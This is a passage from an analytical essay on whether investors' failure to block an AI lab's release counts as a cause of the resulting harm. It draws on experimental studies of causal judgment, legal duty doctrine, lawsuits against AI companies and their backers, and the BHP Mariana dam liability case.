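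Blame is a weaker explanation for the results of an experiment by Hitchcock and Knobe whose scenario involves no people. A machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire both touch a battery, and only the black one is supposed to. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. Clarke and colleagues point out that we might still say the red wire was "to blame" in a broader sense than the moral one, but it is unlikely that participants wanted to punish it.

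In *Causal Supersession*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues instead used a case with no bad outcome. A woman finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique store, and her husband Bill gets the right half. When Bill bought his half, the 120 participants rated his wife 4.78 out of 7 on average for causing the couple to own the pair. When he stole it, her average fell to 3.02. She did the same thing in both versions, and owning the pair wasn't bad, so participants had no need to excuse her.

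The researchers think that Bill's theft makes people imagine him not stealing. If he hadn't stolen, his wife's purchase wouldn't have completed the pair, so the purchase seems less sufficient for the result. In another experiment, they found that one person's wrongdoing lowers another's rating only if both acts are needed for the result. The outage needed both the lab's decision and the investors' silence, so a reckless lab might make Eden's omission seem even less like a cause. Ash might not benefit in the same way, since Kate, the backup, got almost the same score as Janet.

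The evidence about ignorance seems to favor Alicke, because we blame people less for what they couldn't have known. Kirfel and Phillips describe an experiment by Samland and Waldmann in which participants judged someone who unknowingly broke a rule to be no more of a cause than someone who followed it. Defenders of the rival account answered that people are also less inclined to consider what an ignorant person could have done differently, and that judgments about these alternatives closely predicted judgments about causation. Their critics reply that moral judgment may influence which alternatives people consider.

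The wire and bookend cases are good evidence that a wish to blame doesn't explain every effect of norms. But we can't infer from them how much that wish would contribute to a judgment about Ash, who knowingly broke an agreement before a hospital lost its computers. The correlation between judgments of causation and blame doesn't settle this either, since people may blame Ash partly because they think its silence caused the outage.

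### What the experiments leave open

The closest parallels come from small samples. Only 37 participants read that Kate was the backup, and 28 read that she wasn't. The 95% confidence intervals are about 79% to 97% for the first group and 10% to 40% for the second. These ranges are far apart, so Kate's role almost certainly mattered, but 21% is at best a rough estimate of how many people would call Eden's omission a cause.

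Henne and colleagues recruited all their participants in the United States, either online or from university courses. Language may matter too. Willemsen (2018) argues in *Omissions and expectation* that speakers of German, French, Italian and Polish count something as an omission only if someone expected the act, while English speakers use the word more broadly. Participants who read the local word for "omission" in a translated survey might therefore infer that Eden should have acted.

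None of these vignettes includes an investor. The people in them make simple choices, and it is usually obvious what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In a vignette about an investor, participants would also have to think about contracts, companies and large sums of money, and some participants may already dislike investors or AI labs. *Demoralizing causation* (Danks, Rose and Machery, 2013) argues that researchers have drawn overly broad conclusions about norms from one narrow type of data.

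Ordinary judgments may also be wrong about causation. Lewis called the choice of a few causes from among many "invidious discrimination" and set it aside, and Bernstein holds that studies of norms can't reveal how causes work independently of our minds. But Henne and colleagues think the ordinary use of "cause" partly determines what the word refers to. The experiments support McGrath's rule as a theory of causation if Henne and colleagues are right, but only help us predict what people will say about Ash if Lewis or Bernstein is right. Clarke and colleagues take no side, because the answer depends on whether analyzing the concept of causation can tell us about causation itself.

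### A study of the investor case

A new experiment could test the investors directly. Each participant would read about the failed test, the release and one of these parties:

- Ash, which had a veto and had agreed to block failed models.
- Ash, which had a veto but no agreement about how to use it.
- Cedar, which could have withheld a payment that the lab couldn't replace.
- Eden, a rich stranger who could have paid the lab to wait.

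In every version, participants would read that the party's act would have stopped the release, so they wouldn't have to guess. They would then rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree that the party's inaction was "one of the causes" of what followed. Other participants would rate how much the party was to blame, because answering one question might influence the answer to the other.

Two further facts would vary. Either the party had read the report of the failed test or the lab had hidden it, and the release would either disable the hospital's systems or change the color of its screens, which harms nobody. This makes 16 versions. With about 50 causal ratings for each, as in the study of the drivers, the experiment would need 800 participants. Another 200 could read versions in which Ash received the report but never opened it. The blame ratings would need extra participants.

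The two versions of Ash would help us choose between the readings of McGrath's rule. If people count silence as a cause only when Ash had agreed to act, their judgments fit the stricter reading. If they also count it when Ash had only a veto, but still exclude Eden's omission, their judgments fit the broad one. A high rating for Cedar would suggest that people expect investors to use their money as leverage even when they haven't promised to, as the OECD does in its standards.

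The harmless outcome would test Alicke's objection. If Ash's rating falls to about Eden's when only the screens change, blame probably explains much of the difference. If Ash still scores well above Eden, its agreement matters for some other reason. The versions with the hidden report would show whether people hold an investor to an agreement it could not have known it was breaking.

A follow-up could have Cedar give up a veto shortly before the release. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* discusses a similar case, in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. Most people would call Mike more of a cause of the spill than Peter. If they judge the lab and Cedar the same way, they will call the release more of a cause than Cedar's decision to give up the veto, but they may still consider Cedar more of a cause than an investor that never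 had a veto.

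## Check the verdict against the courts

Judges face the problem of profligate causes too. Suppose a child drowns in a shallow pond while ten strangers watch. She would have lived if any of them had waded in, but under English or American law her parents would normally lose a suit against the strangers. The judge could reach that result without deciding whether they caused her death.

### Duty before causation

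When someone sues over a failure to act, the court first asks whether the defendant had a legal duty to act. Without one, the claim fails. If the defendant breached a duty, the court applies the but-for test by asking whether doing what the duty required would have prevented the harm. Courts therefore apply the test only to the few people who had a duty, not to everyone who could have helped.

Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, describes a nanny who puts a child in the bath and leaves to take a phone call. A parent comes home, sees the child struggling and does nothing, and the child drowns. Parents have a legal duty to protect their children, so a court would go on to ask whether this parent could have saved the child. If a burglar had seen the same thing and left, the court would normally find no duty and stop there.

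Companies can use the lack of a duty as a defense. One woman has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to throw out the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. An investor in OpenAI could make the same argument more easily, since investors don't run ChatGPT.

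Courts thus rely on the same two conditions as the stricter reading of McGrath's rule, a duty to act and an act that would have prevented the harm. But McGrath makes both part of causation, whereas a court can treat duty separately from causation. If a judge dismissed the hospital's claim against Eden for lack of a duty, Lewis could still say that Eden was one of the outage's many causes, and Beebee could say that nobody's inaction caused it. The ruling would be consistent with all three views, so it wouldn't be evidence for McGrath's.

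### Omissions as causes in law

Lawyers disagree about what a court is doing when it holds someone responsible for a result they failed to prevent. It may be finding that the omission caused the result. Or it may be relying on a separate ground of responsibility, that the person had a duty to prevent the result and didn't. Stark examines this question by criticizing the work of Andrew Simester, another scholar of criminal law. (Both use "omission" more narrowly than we have here. For them, someone who fails to act without having a legal duty has not omitted anything.)

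Simester's basic kind of causation is a chain of physical reactions that a forensic scientist could trace, such as a knife wound that leads to bleeding and then death. An omission can't be a link in such a chain. He still counts omissions as causes, since a chain may run to its end only because someone failed to break it. Stark replies that this shows why we might hold the person responsible, but not why we should call the omission a cause.

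Several familiar reasons for calling inaction a cause are weak. One is that people ordinarily speak of it that way. A news headline said that an English mother had killed her baby, who drowned after she left him alone in the bath. But she had also run the bath, put him in it and walked out of the room, so "killed" may reflect what she did rather than what she failed to do. The courts' language is no more reliable. In 1893, an English judge said that a woman's failure to do her legal duty had at least hastened a death, "if it did not actually cause it."

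H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote the standard work on causation in law, argued from our expectations. When flowers die, we ask why the gardener didn't water them. Stark thinks this might show only that we hold gardeners responsible for flowers.

Stark accepts Schaffer's argument from double prevention, which holds that if absences could never be causes, even someone who shot a person through the heart would not have caused the death. He concludes that a useful legal concept of causation has to include some absences, but he doesn't claim that it includes every omission. This leaves Ash's case open, because Ash, unlike the shooter, never acted.

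The choice between the two accounts may make little difference to Ash's own liability. Stark suggests that a judge who didn't regard omissions as causes could tell the jury to ask whether the result would have followed if the defendant had done his duty, which is the but-for test without the word "cause."

It could matter more to the lab, which might want to blame Ash. In Stark's main example, a man slashes someone with a knife and the wound becomes infected. The doctor on duty, the victim's sworn enemy, refuses to treat him, and he dies. Simester holds that the doctor's refusal can't relieve the attacker, since "one cannot break causal chains by failing to break them." Stark would let courts separate causing a death from being responsible for it, as German criminal theory does. The attacker would still be a cause of the death, but the doctor's refusal might sometimes make it wrong to hold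 the attacker responsible for it.

Few omissions would relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility for the harm. An omission would do so only if the person who failed to act had a legal duty to act, and the failure was either unforeseeable or a free, deliberate and informed choice. A doctor who forgot to give the antidote to a poison wouldn't relieve the poisoner, because such lapses are foreseeable. A patient who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds wouldn't relieve the man who stabbed her either, because she had no duty to accept it.

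Ash's silence came before the release, so it couldn't have interrupted anything the lab had already started. But suppose Ash could also order the lab to withdraw a model, and that Ash read reports of trouble at hospitals and deliberately ignored them. On Simester's view, this wouldn't change the lab's causal responsibility. On Stark's view, the lab could argue that it would, but the argument would be poor because the lab could have withdrawn the model itself.

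### Suits against the backers of AI companies

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, its chief executive and Microsoft in California. Adams's son had killed her and then himself that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his paranoid beliefs about her, that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of the model he used, and that Microsoft knew about the shortened testing when it approved the model's release in 2024. The defendants also include unnamed OpenAI investors, since California lets plaintiffs sue people whose names they don't yet know and identify them later.

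The claim against Microsoft is about an act, its approval of the release. People generally have a duty to take reasonable care that their actions don't injure others, so the estate can argue that Microsoft gave that approval carelessly. If Microsoft had only learned of the shortened testing and said nothing, the estate would first have to show that Microsoft had a duty to speak. An unnamed investor that merely held shares would be even harder to sue successfully.

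The line between approval and silence isn't always clear. Under the ten-day contract discussed earlier, the lab had to notify Ash of a release, and Ash's silence counted as consent. A hospital's lawyers would say Ash had approved the release, while Ash's lawyers would say their client had done nothing.

Even if Microsoft is proven to have approved the release, its approval still has to pass the but-for test, or some substitute for it. A refusal would have stopped the release if OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, but OpenAI might have gone ahead anyway if it consulted Microsoft only as a courtesy. Whether OpenAI needed consent depends partly on the companies' contracts, since Microsoft's shares alone gave it no power over releases.

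Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI also accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its charitable purpose. That claim failed in May 2026 because Musk had brought it too late, so its failure doesn't establish whether a backer has a duty to act. The claim also concerned active help more than inaction, and the alleged wrong was to a charity's mission rather than to anyone injured by a model.

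A ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more relevant to backers, but it is only preliminary. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Google to continue, including claims that it had supplied part of a defective product and had knowingly assisted the chatbot company. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The claims against Google survived because of allegations about the technology it had provided and what it knew about the dangers. An investor like Cedar, which supplied only money, could argue that its position is different.

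Plaintiffs can also sue only the developer. Such a suit wouldn't show that the backers caused none of the harm, because plaintiffs have other reasons to leave backers out, such as the difficulty of proving that a backer had a duty.

### BHP and the Mariana dam

We can learn more about when a shareholder is liable from a case about a mining disaster. On November 5, 2015, the Fundão Dam near Mariana, in southeast Brazil, collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic meters of mining waste. The flood killed 19 people, destroyed a village and polluted the River Doce as far as the sea. The company Samarco owned and operated the dam. The Brazilian mining company Vale and a subsidiary of BHP, another mining company, each owned half of Samarco.

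More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP's two parent companies in England. Both sides accepted that Brazilian law determined liability (Linklaters, *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*). In November 2025, the trial judge found BHP liable on two grounds.

A Brazilian environmental statute makes polluters pay for damage whether or not they were at fault. It defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the polluting activity. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has said that the law treats alike those who cause damage, those who fail to act when they should, those who don't mind, those who provide the money and those who benefit. If courts applied this literally, every shareholder, lender and satisfied customer might be liable.

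Brazilian courts have set limits on liability, however. *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor* (O'Farrell, 2025) discusses a case in which a ship carrying methanol exploded in port and polluted the water, which led to a fishing ban. Fishermen sued the companies that had bought the methanol. The Superior Court of Justice rejected the claims because the buyers were not responsible for transporting the cargo and would not own it until delivery. The benefit they would have gained from the voyage was not enough to make them liable.

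From such cases, O'Farrell concluded that there is no fixed list of ways to become responsible for an activity. The relevant factors include controlling it, taking part in it, financing it and profiting from it. BHP argued that a company that doesn't run the activity itself is liable only if it breached a duty of safety. She held that such a breach can make a company responsible but isn't essential. This part of Brazilian law thus departs from the usual order, in which duty comes first. It excludes bystanders by limiting liability to those responsible for the activity, and a stranger like Eden has no part in it.

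Ordinary investors have some protection too. The legal experts on both sides agreed that merely holding shares in a polluting company doesn't make anyone a polluter. They cited a case in which a Brazilian court dismissed claims against the controlling shareholder and a minority shareholder of a salt-mining company. Both sides also agreed that a controlling shareholder isn't liable just for having and using its shareholder power, so O'Farrell had to examine what BHP had done at Samarco.

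She found that BHP's Brazilian iron ore team was involved in Samarco's activities "at every level," from strategy to detailed operations, as quoted in Fraser (2026), *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, the later ruling on BHP's request to appeal. BHP had representatives on all of Samarco's committees. She also considered BHP's part in particular projects, including one to raise the dam and one to increase production of iron ore pellets by 38.6%, which sent more waste to the dam. She concluded that BHP and Vale controlled and operated Samarco in practice.

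The other ground was negligence, where the reasoning followed the usual order. According to Browne Jacobson's *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group UK*, BHP had a duty to avoid harm because it controlled Samarco, participated fully in running the dam and had taken on responsibility for assessing and managing the risks. The duty covered omissions as well as acts. Linklaters' *English High Court rules in claimants favour in Brazilian dam liability judgment* describes it as a duty to take positive action to remedy the dam's defects.

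The court then considered what BHP knew, or should have known, by August 2014, more than a year before the collapse. The dam had repeatedly seeped and cracked. According to the Law Gazette, O'Farrell found it imprudent to keep raising the dam without a proper written analysis of whether a realigned section was stable. She held it "inconceivable" that anyone who had seen such an analysis would have decided to continue.

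The judge applied the but-for test to an omission, the missing analysis, by working out what people would have done if they had read it. A court could reason the same way about an investor that took over a lab's safety reviews and then released a model without one.

The claimants also argued that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder under Brazilian company law, but this claim failed. In a later ruling on costs in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, O'Farrell (2026) explains that this law gave the claimants no independent right to sue. So BHP's duty to the people downstream came from its conduct at Samarco rather than from its shareholding.

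O'Farrell refused BHP permission to appeal against the findings on liability, and the Court of Appeal also refused on May 6, 2026. The court held that none of BHP's grounds had a real prospect of success, according to One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers. The findings therefore stand, but the claimants still have to prove their losses. A trial on the remaining issues, including the amount of damages, will run from the second half of 2027 into 2028.

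The Court of Appeal's refusal adds only limited support. English judges treat foreign law as a question of fact, and Fraser stresses that appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's findings of fact. He asked whether the evidence allowed O'Farrell's findings, not whether he would have made the same ones. The judgment also concerns Brazilian law, so it doesn't establish what duties an investor would have under English or American law.

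Brazil's criminal courts have treated BHP differently. *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* (Fonseca, September 2026) reported that an appeals court had convicted Samarco and three former managers but left the acquittals of Vale and BHP in place. The civil and criminal results don't necessarily conflict, because a criminal conviction generally requires stronger proof than a civil judgment and may require a different kind of fault. But anyone who inferred causation directly from the verdicts would have to conclude that BHP both did and did not cause the collapse.

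### Where liability and causation come apart

For Eden, courts and McGrath's rule normally lead to similar results. Eden had no contract with the lab and no part in its business, so a court would find no duty and dismiss the claim. In the unusual case where Eden alone has seen the test report and could stop the release with a phone call, McGrath's rule may count Eden's silence as a cause, but an English or American court would still normally find no legal duty.

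Ash's case is harder. If Ash had agreed with the lab to block any model that failed its safety test, Ash's silence was a cause of the outage under McGrath's rule, no matter to whom Ash owed the duty. A court would also ask whether Ash owed a duty to the hospital, which was not a party to the agreement. The hospital could argue that Ash had taken on the safety checks for the benefit of the lab's customers, and that the hospital had relied on those checks when it bought the model. If that argument failed, the hospital would lose even though Ash broke its agreement and a veto would have prevented the outage.

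The BHP judgment is of limited help to the hospital. Like BHP, Ash had taken on some responsibility for managing a risk. But BHP was deeply involved in Samarco's operations, while Ash only received reports and could say no. The comparison would be closer if Ash's staff had sat on the lab's safety committee and decided which tests to run.

Ash's legal position would be stronger if it had a bare veto. The OECD's voluntary standards can make Ash's silence a cause under McGrath's rule, but they don't by themselves give the hospital a right to sue. A judge might treat them as evidence of what a careful investor does, but courts usually consider whether Ash was careful only after the hospital has shown that Ash owed it a duty.

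Cedar's non-voting shares would protect it under most rules, because providing money doesn't ordinarily create a duty to stop providing it. If Cedar had promised to withhold its next payment, McGrath's rule could still count its failure to withhold the money as a cause. But the hospital would have to show that the promise gave Cedar a duty to the hospital.

A statute like Brazil's could produce the opposite mismatch, making an investor liable even though its omission made no difference. As O'Farrell summarizes the law, it requires a factual link between the polluting activity and the damage. A financier responsible for the activity could therefore be liable even if another lender would have replaced its money the next day. Each polluter is also liable for the full amount, however small its contribution, and can then sue the others to recover their shares. It is uncertain whether financing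 alone could make an investor responsible, because BHP had controlled Samarco as well as funded it, so the case didn't rest on funding alone. The statute also covers environmental damage, which doesn't include the failure of a hospital computer system.
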